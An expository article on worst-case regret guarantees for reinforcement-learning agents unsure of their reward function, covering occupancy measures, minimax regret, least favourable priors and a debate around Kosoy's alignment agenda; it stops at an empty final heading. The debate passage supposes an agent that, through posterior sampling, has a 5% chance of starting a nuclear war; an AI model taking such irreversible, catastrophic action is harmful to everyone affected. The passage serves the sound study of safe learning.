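# Worst-case performance guarantees for agents under uncertainty about the reward function

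## Agents, reward functions and regret

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and tries to make the total reward large. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, so it determines what counts as good behaviour. For example, a hospital robot should act differently if the reward function favours speed than if it favours quiet.

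Much of the theory assumes that the reward function is known. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner has the reward function in advance and must learn only how the environment responds to actions, though they add that one can often relax this assumption. In practice, the reward function may be the harder of the two to obtain. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out that people struggle to quantify their preferences precisely, that they must do so for every state and action, and that they may confuse a state's immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that designers also tend to adjust reward functions by trial and error, so the final version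 may not exist yet when the agent gathers its data.

An agent in this position can still have a worst-case guarantee, which is a limit on its loss that holds for every reward function in a stated set, called the reward class. Stating such a guarantee exactly requires some formal concepts, most of them from the theory of Markov decision processes.

### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent making a sequence of decisions whose outcomes can be random. The finite-horizon version has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps, called the horizon. An episode starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. At step h, the agent sees the current state s, picks an action a and receives the reward r_h(s, a). The next state is then drawn from the distribution P_h(· | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this distribution depends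 only on the current step, state and action.

With finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a list of S × A × H numbers. For example, ten states, four actions and five steps give a list of 200 numbers, so one can treat each reward function as a point in 200-dimensional space and a reward class as a region of that space.

A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action at each step and state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value of the policy, V(π, r), is its expected total reward in an episode under the reward function r. Textbooks usually leave r out of the notation because they consider only one reward function, but it is needed here because the reward function is uncertain.

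If the transition probabilities and the reward function are both known, one can find an optimal policy by working backwards from the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest reward. At each earlier step, the best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of what follows. Some single action attains the maximum at every step, so at least one optimal policy is always deterministic, as Chen and colleagues note. This result holds for one known reward function and does not automatically carry over to an agent that must guard against several.

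Some papers instead use a discounted MDP, which has no last step. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is less than 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

### Occupancy measures and the linearity of value

The occupancy measure of a policy describes how often the policy visits each state-action pair. In the finite-horizon setting, its entry μ_h(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h.

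Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and can wait or drive at each of two steps. Driving from the depot gets it to the ward with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it at the depot. Once at the ward, it stays there. Under the policy "drive first, then wait", the occupancy measure has three nonzero entries: 1 for driving at the depot at step one, 0.8 for waiting at the ward at step two, and 0.2 for waiting at the depot at step two.

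The expected reward at step h is the probability of each state and action times its reward, added up. Expectations of sums are sums of expectations, so the value of the whole episode is

V(π, r) = Σ μ_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a) = ⟨μ_π, r⟩,

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions, and the angle brackets denote the inner product of two lists of numbers (multiply entry by entry, then add). Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, start from the same identity, and most of the proofs in this field lean on it somewhere.

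In this formula, the policy and the environment determine μ_π, and the reward function supplies only the weights. If the robot earns 1 for waiting at the ward, 0.1 for waiting at the depot and nothing for driving, the value of "drive first, then wait" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it instead earns 1 for waiting at the depot and nothing otherwise, the value is 0.2, which can be calculated from the same μ_π without running the robot again.

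Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. Ridel and Cohen list the conditions: the entries are non-negative, the entries for each step add up to one, and the probability that flows into a state from one step equals the total occupancy of that state at the next. In the example, the 0.8 at the ward must equal 0.8 times the occupancy of "drive at the depot". Conversely, any table that meets these conditions belongs to some policy. To recover it, divide μ_h(s, a) by the total occupancy of s at step h. (Where that total is zero the policy never reaches the state, and any choice of action there will do.)

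All of these conditions are linear, so the valid occupancy measures form a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Choosing the best policy for a given r then means maximising a linear function over this polytope. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. The method in *Online Resource Allocation in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2023) relies on this formulation.

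The robot can also randomise between policies. If it tosses a fair coin at the start to decide between "drive first, then wait" and "wait twice", its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. With the first set of rewards, the two policies have values 0.82 and 0.2, so the coin toss has value 0.51.

Linearity in r also limits the effect of small errors in the rewards. The entries of μ_π add up to H over the episode, so if two reward functions differ by at most δ in every entry, any policy's values under them differ by at most Hδ. Chen and colleagues prove the discounted counterpart, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. Papers scale visit frequencies differently. Regan and Boutilier's add up to 1/(1 − γ), while Chen and colleagues multiply by 1 − γ so that theirs add up to one.

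### Regret

The regret of a policy under a reward function is the value of the best policy for that reward function minus the value of the policy itself:

Reg(π, r) = max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r) = max over μ′ of ⟨μ′ − μ_π, r⟩.

Regan and Boutilier use the second form, with μ′ ranging over the polytope of occupancy measures. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal for r. It also goes by other names, such as the "suboptimality gap" in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). A policy with regret at most ε is ε-optimal.

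The robot's best policy under the first set of rewards is "drive first, then wait", so that policy has zero regret. Under the second set, waiting twice at the depot would have earned 2, but "drive first, then wait" earns only 0.2, so its regret is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8.

Two consequences of the formula are useful later. If r is fixed, the value of the best policy is constant, so the regret of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their regrets. If π is fixed, regret is a maximum of linear functions of r and is therefore convex in r. This means the regret under a blend of two reward functions is never greater than the larger of the regrets under each one.

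When an agent updates its policy over K episodes, "regret" often means the sum of the regrets of all K policies. Chen and colleagues analyse UCB-VI, an algorithm of this kind that acts on deliberately optimistic estimates of value. With high probability, its total regret is Õ(√(SAH³K)) once K is large enough. Dividing by K gives an average regret of about √(SAH³/K), which falls below ε after roughly SAH³/ε² episodes. A policy picked at random from the K policies is then ε-optimal with high probability. The number of episodes needed to reach a given accuracy is called the sample complexity.

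An upper bound of O(g) means that a quantity is at most some fixed constant times g, and a lower bound of Ω(g) means that it is at least some fixed constant times g. A tilde, as in Õ, means that the expression also leaves out logarithmic factors. The notation therefore describes only the rate of growth. For example, if the number of episodes grows as SAH³/ε², doubling the number of states S doubles the number of episodes, and halving the error ε quadruples it.

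### Why the rewards need bounds

Regret has the same units as reward. Multiplying every entry of r by a positive number k also multiplies the value of every policy by k, because value is linear in r. The ranking of policies and the set of optimal policies stay the same, but each regret is multiplied by k. Adding a constant c to every entry adds cH to the value of every policy. This changes neither the ranking nor the regret, because cH cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's.

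Regret scales with the rewards, so a worst case over reward functions is meaningful only if their size is limited. The robot's regret of 1.8 becomes 18 if the rewards are ten times as large. If the reward class contains every positive multiple of r, the supremum (least upper bound) of regret is infinite for any policy that is not optimal under r, so a nearly optimal policy gets the same score as a very bad one.

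The usual remedy is to require each reward to lie between 0 and 1, as Jin and colleagues do "for normalization". Values then lie between 0 and H, and no regret exceeds H. If the rewards instead lie between m and M, even if some are negative, subtracting m and dividing by M − m puts them in the unit interval and divides each regret by M − m. The algorithms in *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (2014) can use this kind of rescaling, but they perform worse than they need to if the assumed range is much wider than the true one.

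Rescaling also requires knowing the range. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) shows how not knowing it affects regret. In a bandit problem, the simplest case of learning from rewards, there is one state and the agent chooses T times from a fixed set of options, each with a noisy reward. If the range is known, one strategy can keep its total regret to about √T (up to logarithms) on every problem and also to the order of ln T on each fixed problem as T grows. If the range is unknown, a strategy whose worst-case regret grows like √T, in units of the range, must have regret of at least order √T on every fixed problem where some option is worse than another. The proof gives an inferior option a tiny chance of a reward so large that the option becomes the best. An agent that doesn't know the upper limit on rewards can rule this out only by trying the inferior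 option again and again.

Rewards can also be bounded per episode instead of per step. Ridel and Cohen compare their results with earlier work that limits the total reward of an episode to 1. Converting from a per-step bound to this convention divides the rewards by H, so an accuracy of ε becomes ε/H and a 1/ε² term in the sample complexity becomes H²/ε². Two published bounds can therefore appear to differ by a factor of H² only because they use different conventions.

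The scale of a single reward function is arbitrary, but scale matters when regrets are compared across a class of reward functions. Doubling one function in the class leaves its optimal policies unchanged but makes it count for twice as much in the comparison. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes the effect of scale by dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can have under the same reward function.

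Only three kinds of change to a reward function, alone or combined, leave the ranking of all policies intact in a given discounted MDP. The first is positive scaling. The second is any change to how the reward depends on the next state that preserves the average for each state and action. The third is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Adding a constant is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere. This ambiguity matters when inferring a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one should expect it to be irreducible, because different reward functions can lead to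 exactly the same optimal policy.

### A running example

A much smaller problem than the robot's illustrates most of what follows. It has one state and one step, and the agent chooses among three options, A, B and C. Its occupancy measure is then the list of probabilities with which it picks each option. There are three possible reward functions. r1 assigns 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.3 to C. In the same order, r2 assigns 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and r3 assigns 0, 1 and 0.

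In each row, an option's regret is the largest reward minus that option's reward. Under r1 the best option is A, with reward 1, so B has regret 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and C has regret 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

| Reward function | Rewards of A, B, C | Best option | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1, 0.5, 0.3 | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| r2 | 0, 0.2, 0.3 | C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| r3 | 0, 1, 0 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

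## Why the guarantee is a supremum over a class

The table above gives three regrets for each option, one per reward function. An agent that does not know which reward function applies needs some way to combine them. A worst-case guarantee uses the largest, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. An infinite class may have no largest regret, so the general definition uses the supremum. The obvious alternative is an average. The argument for preferring the supremum runs as follows:

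1. The designer does not know the reward function.
2. A regret bound for a single reward function is trivial, because some policy has no regret under it.
3. An average over reward functions requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over them, and the prior may be wrong.
4. The bound should therefore hold for every reward function in a stated class.

### How well the premises hold

Designers are rarely completely ignorant of the reward function. Regan and Boutilier list three sources of partial knowledge: bounds that a user or expert supplies, answers to questions about preferences, and observations of how the user behaves. Each source rules out some reward functions and leaves a set R. The argument requires only that R has more than one member. Partial knowledge can also settle part of the decision. If R contains only r1 and r3, the agent can discard C without knowing which of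 the two is true, because B earns more than C under both.

For every reward function r, some policy π has zero regret (∀r ∃π: Reg(π, r) = 0). A bound for one reward function is therefore trivial if π can depend on r. With the quantifiers in this order it can, so the statement holds for any class but doesn't help a designer who doesn't know r. A bound for one reward function is still informative if the agent lacks some other knowledge. The UCB-VI bound described earlier assumes known rewards but holds for every set of transition probabilities, so its supremum is over environments. If the agent also knows the environment and has unlimited computation, it can compute an optimal policy, and the bound is trivial again.

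If the prior is wrong, the actual regret can be much larger than the expected regret. Suppose the designer gives r1 a probability of 95% and r3 a probability of 5%. The Bayesian regret, which is the average under this prior, is 0.05 for A and 0.475 for B, so the designer chooses A. If r3 is the true reward function, the regret is 1, which is 20 times the Bayesian regret. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, show that the Bayesian regret under the correct prior is at most k times the Bayesian regret under the assumed prior. Here k is the largest ratio, over all reward functions, of the probability under the correct prior to the probability under the assumed one. In the example, the correct prior would give r3 a probability of 1, so k is 1/0.05 = 20 and the limit is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which equals the actual regret. If the assumed prior gives the true reward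 function a probability of zero, k is infinite and there is no limit.

A moderately wrong prior is therefore tolerable. In some problems the prior hardly matters, because regret is about the same for every member of the class. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a bandit problem in which the unknown reward function is given by a direction in space and the options fill a ball around the origin. No direction is special, so most reasonable algorithms have the same regret for every direction, and their average regret under a uniform prior equals their worst-case regret. The premise about priors matters most where regret varies widely across the class and the prior gives little weight to the bad cases.

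AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, is an extreme case. Its prior favours environments that short programs can describe, and the choice of reference computer determines which programs are short. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and no known theorem limits the effect. Requiring only Pareto optimality does not help. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and every policy meets this condition in the class of all computable environments.

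A designer who distrusts any single prior can ask for a bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior on R. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that, for any policy, the largest Bayesian regret over all priors equals the largest regret over individual environments. Their proof also works for reward functions. Bayesian regret is an average of the regrets under each reward function, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and a prior that puts all its weight on the worst reward function reaches that maximum. Bounding Bayesian regret for every prior on R is therefore the same as bounding the supremum of regret over the reward functions in R.

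Choosing R is like choosing a prior in one respect, since leaving a reward function out has the same effect as giving it zero probability. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) explicitly makes a realizability assumption, which is that the class contains the true model. If it doesn't, the guarantee may fail, which is a drawback of small classes. But choosing a class requires no judgement about how probable its members are. A prior on r1, r2 and r3 requires two probabilities, which determine the third, and the worst-case bound holds whatever they are. Mistakes are also easier to guard against with a class, because adding an unnecessary reward function to R may weaken the bound but cannot make it false, whereas raising one probability in a prior always lowers another.

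Some approaches fall in between. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes agents that maximise the smallest expected value over a convex set of probability distributions. The same idea works with regret. Suppose R contains r1 and r3, and the designer is sure only that r3 has a probability of at most 20%. The best choice is then A, whose expected regret is at most 0.2. But this bounds only the average, and A's regret is still 1 if r3 is true.

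### Three orders of quantifiers

A guarantee for every reward function in R has three common versions, which differ in when the agent finds out about the reward function.

In a fixed-policy guarantee, the agent never finds out, and one policy must serve the whole class:

∃π ∀r ∈ R: Reg(π, r) ≤ ε.

The smallest ε for which this holds is the minimax regret of R. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses this definition for a finite set of MDPs that share their states and actions but may differ in rewards, transitions and starting states.

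In an exploration guarantee, the agent first gathers a data set D using an exploration procedure E. Someone then reveals r, and a planning procedure computes a policy from D and r:

∃E, plan: with probability at least 1 − δ over D, ∀r ∈ R: Reg(plan(D, r), r) ≤ ε.

Here the policy may depend on r but the data may not. The guarantee also requires that, with probability 1 − δ, a single data set is good for all of R at once. A guarantee that each reward function separately has a 95% chance of a good data set would be weaker, because with three reward functions, up to 15% of data sets could fail for at least one of them.

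In a learning guarantee, the agent receives feedback about r while it acts, and one learning procedure L must serve the whole class:

∃L ∀r ∈ R: E_r[Σ Reg(π_k, r)] ≤ B(K).

The sum runs over K episodes, π_k is the policy in episode k, and E_r is the expectation when the feedback comes from r. The bound B(K) should grow more slowly than K, so that the average regret per episode shrinks. Foster and colleagues study guarantees of this kind, assuming that the agent observes a reward after each decision, but Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction" outside a few settings with simple, measurable goals.

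Two reward functions are enough to separate the three. Let R contain r1 and r3, and let the agent choose 100 times. C is never worth choosing, so we can describe a fixed policy by its probability p of choosing A. Its regret per round is 0.5(1 − p) under r1 and p under r3. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 1/3. So the best fixed policy has a total regret of about 33 under either reward function.

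If someone reveals r before the agent acts, the total regret is 0. There are no transitions to learn here, so D can be empty. If the agent instead observes its reward without noise after each round, one round is enough to identify the reward function. A earns 1 under r1 and 0 under r3, while B earns 0.5 under r1 and 1 under r3, so either choice reveals which function is the true one. The agent makes only its first choice without knowing r, and the worst-case regret of that choice is at least 1/3. The lowest possible worst-case total over 100 rounds is therefore 1/3, a hundredth of the best fixed policy's worst-case regret.

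A fixed-policy guarantee of ε implies an exploration guarantee of ε and a learning guarantee of Kε, because the planner can ignore r and the learner can ignore its feedback. The example shows that the converse is false. An exploration guarantee also does not imply an equally good learning guarantee, because if the rewards are very noisy, the learner needs many rounds to distinguish r1 from r3, while an agent that is told r still has no regret. A learning guarantee does not ensure that the learner's data is useful for other reward functions. For example, a delivery robot that earns rewards only in the east wing will soon stop visiting the west wing, so its data will help little if the rewards later move there.

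### The least favourable prior

For fixed policies, the worst-case and Bayesian approaches are linked by a theorem. Write L(π, β) for the Bayesian regret of policy π under the prior β. If the decision process is finite, the policies may randomise, and R is compact (for a set of lists of numbers, this means closed and bounded), then

min over π of max over r of Reg(π, r) = max over β of min over π of L(π, β).

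The left side is the minimax regret. On the right, an opponent picks the prior that maximises the agent's lowest achievable Bayesian regret. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) describes the right side as a game in which the environment moves first and the agent then picks the best policy for that prior.

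One direction is easy to prove. For any prior, the best achievable Bayesian regret is at most the Bayesian regret of any particular policy, which is at most that policy's worst-case regret. The best achievable Bayesian regret under any prior is therefore a lower bound on the minimax regret, so the right side cannot exceed the left. This direction alone lets us prove lower bounds on the minimax regret by choosing a prior.

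The other direction uses the linearity from the previous section. For each r, regret is linear in the policy's occupancy measure μ, so Bayesian regret, which is the average of these regrets weighted by the prior β, is linear in μ for a given β. It is also linear in β for a given μ. Since μ and β range over compact convex sets and Bayesian regret is continuous, the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved for finite games and others extended, lets us swap the minimum and maximum. As shown above, the largest Bayesian regret over priors equals the largest regret over reward functions, and this completes the proof.

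Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for finitely many MDPs with unknown transitions and a known reward function, but their argument relies only on the linearity. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) proves a counterpart for learning procedures in bandit problems with finitely many possible outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues left open whether the equality also holds for the broad, continuous families of priors common in Bayesian reinforcement learning.

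The opponent needs a prior because if it announced a single reward function r, the agent would play the best policy for r and have no regret. The same would be true if it announced an average of several reward functions. For example, the average of r1 and r3 assigns 0.5 to A and 0.75 to B, so B has zero regret under that average. But under a prior that gives r1 and r3 equal probability, B's Bayesian regret is 0.25, because half the time the agent would have done better with A.

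In the two-reward example, let q be the prior probability of r3. The Bayesian regret of A is q and that of B is 0.5(1 − q). The agent picks the action with the smaller regret, so the opponent maximises the smaller regret by setting the two equal, at q = 1/3. Both regrets are then 1/3, which is also the minimax regret. Adding r2 back doesn't change the minimax regret, because the policy that chooses A a third of the time and B otherwise has regret 1/6 under r2, which is below 1/3. The least favourable prior for the whole running example therefore gives r2 no weight.

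Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a policy that is optimal under the least favourable prior need not be minimax. At q = 1/3, A and B have the same Bayesian regret, so always choosing A is optimal under that prior, yet its worst-case regret is 1. Only one mixture of the two has a worst-case regret of 1/3. The theorem also requires randomised policies, because the best deterministic choice, B, has a worst-case regret of 0.5, while the right side of the equation is still 1/3.

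By the theorem, someone who rejects priors and someone who accepts the least favourable one will compute the same best achievable regret, and each can use the other's methods to prove bounds. The theorem does not establish which prior to believe. The least favourable prior depends on the stakes and ignores evidence about which reward function is true. If B's reward under r1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the least favourable probability of r3 falls from 1/3 to 1/11, although nobody has learned anything about whether r3 is true. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same dependence in bandit problems, where the least favourable priors they computed numerically changed with the number of options and the discount factor.

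Their experiments give a reason not to treat a uniform prior as a safe default. In problems with 16 possible MDPs, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the policy that was optimal under a uniform prior. Some advantage is inevitable because the minimax policy minimises worst-case regret, but the size of the gap shows that the uniform prior was far from the least favourable one. Russo and Van Roy similarly advise against a uniform prior when strong worst-case bounds are the goal, and suggest giving more weight to the worst possibilities.

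Critics of worst-case reasoning can reply that the worst case may be implausible. Suppose the designer gives r3 a probability of 1 in 1,000. The minimax policy still chooses B two-thirds of the time, so under r1, which is almost certainly true, it loses 1/3 in every round. Always choosing A has an expected regret of only 0.001. This is a serious objection to a fixed policy, and within the worst-case approach the designer can only remove r3 from the class and accept a regret of 1 if that was a mistake. The objection is much weaker against learning procedures when feedback soon rules out the unlikely reward function. The learner in the example loses 1/3 only once, which averages about 0.0003 per round over 1,000 rounds.

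### Kosoy's case for regret bounds, and the replies

Researchers who want a general theory of agents also disagree about whether to seek a good average or a guarantee for every member of a class. Kosoy's research programme seeks such a theory as a basis for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes her method as "desiderata-first", meaning that she states precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. Her main candidates for these criteria are regret bounds over a class. The classes usually contain whole environments, which can differ in their reward functions and in other ways.

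In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy notes that AIXI is optimal on average by definition but need not be optimal in any particular environment. She gives three reasons for wanting a stronger guarantee. First, on her account, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so learning which hypothesis in a set is true means converging to the behaviour that is optimal for whichever hypothesis is true. A regret bound over the set then shows what the agent can learn and how fast, including whether an AI system could learn human values from the available information in a practical amount of time. Second, there is only one actual universe, and a good average over many possible ones does not explain why an agent should do well in it. Third, evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can write code and design rockets,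 which hints that some guarantee holds across environments.

The argument from learning applies directly to reward functions and is the strongest of the three. The point about the single universe restates the worry about wrong priors. The evolutionary argument is more speculative, because a prior that happened to suit the world could produce the same versatility.

A commenter on the agenda's 2018 version made a similar point, and proposed giving the agent a good fixed prior instead of asking for optimality across a broad class. The commenter worried mainly about irreversible mistakes. Posterior sampling, a learning method with regret bounds for some classes, picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts optimally for it. The commenter argued that if the agent gave a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, it would have a 5% chance of starting one in each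 learning period. Kosoy expected an agent to discard such a hypothesis before acting on it, but she agreed that no agent can have a regret bound over a class in which the wrong first move is fatal and nothing reveals in advance which move that is. She concluded that the theory should restrict the class, while the commenter thought it should drop the demand for such bounds.

Kosoy replied that simple priors can fail badly too. If an agent's prior makes it plausible enough that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, the agent never lifts the arm and so never learns that doing so is safe. She also thought that intelligent agents' success in the actual world could not be a coincidence. The commenter answered that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work. But the commenter conceded that we need to explain why any simple prior works in this universe, and that Bayesian theory alone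 does not explain it.

Kosoy conceded that one could define intelligence as approximate optimality under a prior, though she suspected this was the wrong approach. Even under that definition, she wrote, regret bounds would remain useful for guaranteeing that an AI system acquires human knowledge and values. Acquiring human values involves uncertainty about the reward function, and an evolutionary defence of priors is weaker there, because an agent whose prior suits the physical world may still have a poor prior over what a particular user wants.

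The two sides are closer for learners than for fixed policies. A commenter on the essay about Kosoy's approach argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit under some natural prior. If the prior gives a reward function r a positive probability w, the regret under r is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. So if the average regret per episode tends to zero under the prior, it also tends to zero under every such r, though perhaps much more slowly. If the Bayesian regret per episode falls as 1/√K and w is 1 in 1,000, guaranteeing the same regret per episode under r may take a million times as many episodes with this bound.

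## Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Suppose that an agent must commit to one policy and never finds out which reward function in the class R is the true one. The designer can then judge policies by their worst-case value or by their worst-case regret. The maximin value of R is the largest value that a policy can secure under every reward function in the class:

max over π of min over r ∈ R of V(π, r).

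The corresponding figure for regret is the minimax regret defined earlier:

min over π of max over r ∈ R of Reg(π, r).

The two criteria can lead to opposite choices. Let R contain r1 and r2 from the running example, where r1 assigns 1, 0.5 and 0.3 to A, B and C, and r2 assigns them 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest reward is 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, so the maximin choice is C, with a value of 0.3. Randomising can't raise this value, because no option earns more than 0.3 under r2.

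The largest regret is 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.7 for C, so A is the best deterministic choice for minimax regret. A mixture of A and C does better. If the agent picks A with probability p and C otherwise, its expected regret is 0.7(1 − p) under r1 and 0.3p under r2. Both are 0.21 at p = 0.7. No other policy does better, because under the least favourable prior, which gives r2 a probability of 0.7, A and C both have a Bayesian regret of 0.21 and B has 0.22.

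An agent that picks C gives up 0.7 under r1 to gain 0.3 under r2. Regan and Boutilier call maximin policies conservative and prefer minimax regret, which penalises a policy under r only if another policy has a higher value under the same r. Also, if rewards are never negative and R includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, so maximin cannot distinguish between them.

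The right criterion depends on what the designer fears. If a reward below 0.2 means bankruptcy, A is a poor choice, even though the best option under r2 would have earned only 0.3. *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Xu, 2009) gives portfolio management as an example where regret is appropriate, because investors often aim to beat the market, and the same growth can count as a success or a failure depending on how others did.

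The mixture's 0.21 is an expected regret, so the agent still loses 0.7 if the random draw gives C and r1 is true. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that randomised policies can also be hard to explain to practitioners, for example in health care, because they delegate part of the decision to a random number generator. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that, for medical treatments and similar choices, the minimax-regret policy randomises only if the data leave open whether the treatment helps or harms. Without randomisation, the minimax-regret choice is to treat if the largest possible benefit exceeds the largest possible harm.

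### Zero points and scales

The reward functions r2, r2 plus 0.5, and three times r2 all have the same optimal policies, so someone who observes only what a person would choose if r2 were true cannot tell them apart. But replacing r2 with either of the other two can change the choice of an agent that is unsure between r1 and r2. In the table below, r1 stays the same, and the numbers in brackets are the value secured or the worst-case regret.

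| Version of r2 | Rewards of A, B, C | Maximin policy | Best single option for regret | Best mixture for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0.2, 0.3 | C (0.3) | A (0.3) | A 70%, C 30% (0.21) |
| Plus 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | A 50%, C 50% (0.65) | A (0.3) | A 70%, C 30% (0.21) |
| Tripled | 0, 0.6, 0.9 | A 37.5%, C 62.5% (0.56) | B (0.5) | A 44%, C 56% (0.39) |

Adding 0.5 to r2 changes the maximin policy because r2 is no longer the worse case for every option. It doesn't change any regrets, because the constant cancels when one value is subtracted from another. Tripling r2 changes the choice under both criteria. A's regret under r2 rises from 0.3 to 0.9, so B, with a largest regret of 0.5, becomes the best single option by regret. Maximin requires the reward functions to have comparable zero points and scales, while minimax regret requires only comparable scales. Multiplying every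 reward function in the class by the same positive number doesn't change either choice.

Rewards sometimes share a common scale, for instance if they are all amounts of money. But if r1 and r2 describe the preferences of two different users, it may not be clear what it means for one user's loss of 0.3 to be smaller than the other's loss of 0.5. A designer could divide each user's regret by the gap between that user's best and worst options, in the manner of STARC. The gaps are 0.7 and 0.3, and the best mixture becomes a fair coin toss between A and C. This assumes that both users have the same amount at stake, which is a moral or practical judgement that the reward functions do not contain.

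A designer who knows only that the correct scale of r2 is between one and three times the original can include every version of r2 in that range in R. Regret grows in proportion to the scale, so the largest version is always the worst, and the agent should act as in the last row of the table. The guarantee then holds for every scale in the range, but the guaranteed maximum regret rises from 0.21 to 0.39.

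### Dependence on the available options

A common objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that the agent does not choose. Suppose a new option D earns 0 under r1 and 1 under r2. The regrets of A, B and C under r1 don't change, but the best reward under r2 is now 1, so A's regret there rises to 1 and C's to 0.7. The largest regrets are 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.7 for C and 1 for D. An agent that must pick a single option now switches from A to C, although A and C earn what they did before.

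The problem remains when the agent can randomise. If D earns only 0.4 under r2, adding it shifts the best mixture from 70% A and 30% C to 60% A and 40% C, even though the agent never picks D. The new mixture has a worst-case regret of 0.28. Such a shift cannot happen under maximin, because adding an option doesn't change the value of the others. If the best policy in the larger set doesn't use D, it was already the best policy without D.

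A defender of regret can reply that D is relevant because it shows that much more was attainable under r2, so an agent that picks A gives up more if r2 is true. This reply is convincing if D is a real alternative, but much less so if nobody would ever approve D. The designer should therefore decide which policies belong in the comparison. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* makes this decision explicit by measuring regret against the best policy in a stated class, which need not contain every possible policy.

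### The worst case lies at a corner

A class of reward functions is often a polytope, for example when the designer knows a lower and an upper bound for each reward. It then has infinitely many members, but only its corners need to be checked to find the worst-case regret of a fixed policy.

To prove this, let c1, …, cn be the corners. Any reward function r in the polytope is a mixture Σ λ_i c_i, where the weights λ_i are non-negative and add up to one. If μ′ is the occupancy measure of an optimal policy for r, then

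Reg(π, r) = ⟨μ′ − μ_π, r⟩ = Σ λ_i ⟨μ′ − μ_π, c_i⟩ ≤ Σ λ_i Reg(π, c_i) ≤ max over i of Reg(π, c_i).

The first inequality holds because regret under c_i compares π with the best policy for c_i, which does at least as well under c_i as μ′ does. So no reward function inside the polytope gives π more regret than the worst corner does.

By the same argument, adding every mixture of the given reward functions to a class doesn't change any policy's worst-case regret, so the minimax regret also stays the same. The equal mixture of r1 and r2 assigns 0.5, 0.35 and 0.3 to A, B and C. Under it, the policy that picks A 70% of the time and C otherwise has value 0.44, so its regret is 0.06, well below 0.21. The minimax regret is therefore the same for {r1, r2} as for the infinite class of all their mixtures, but adding a single reward function that isn't one of the mixtures, such as r3, can raise it.

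The number of members is thus a poor guide to how demanding a class is, and the difficulty of computing the bound depends more on the number of corners. With ten states, five actions and a separate interval for the reward of each state-action pair, the class is a box in 50 dimensions with 2^50 corners, or about 10^15. The proof also assumes that all members have the same transition probabilities, because otherwise a policy would not have a single occupancy measure.

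### Computing the minimax-regret policy

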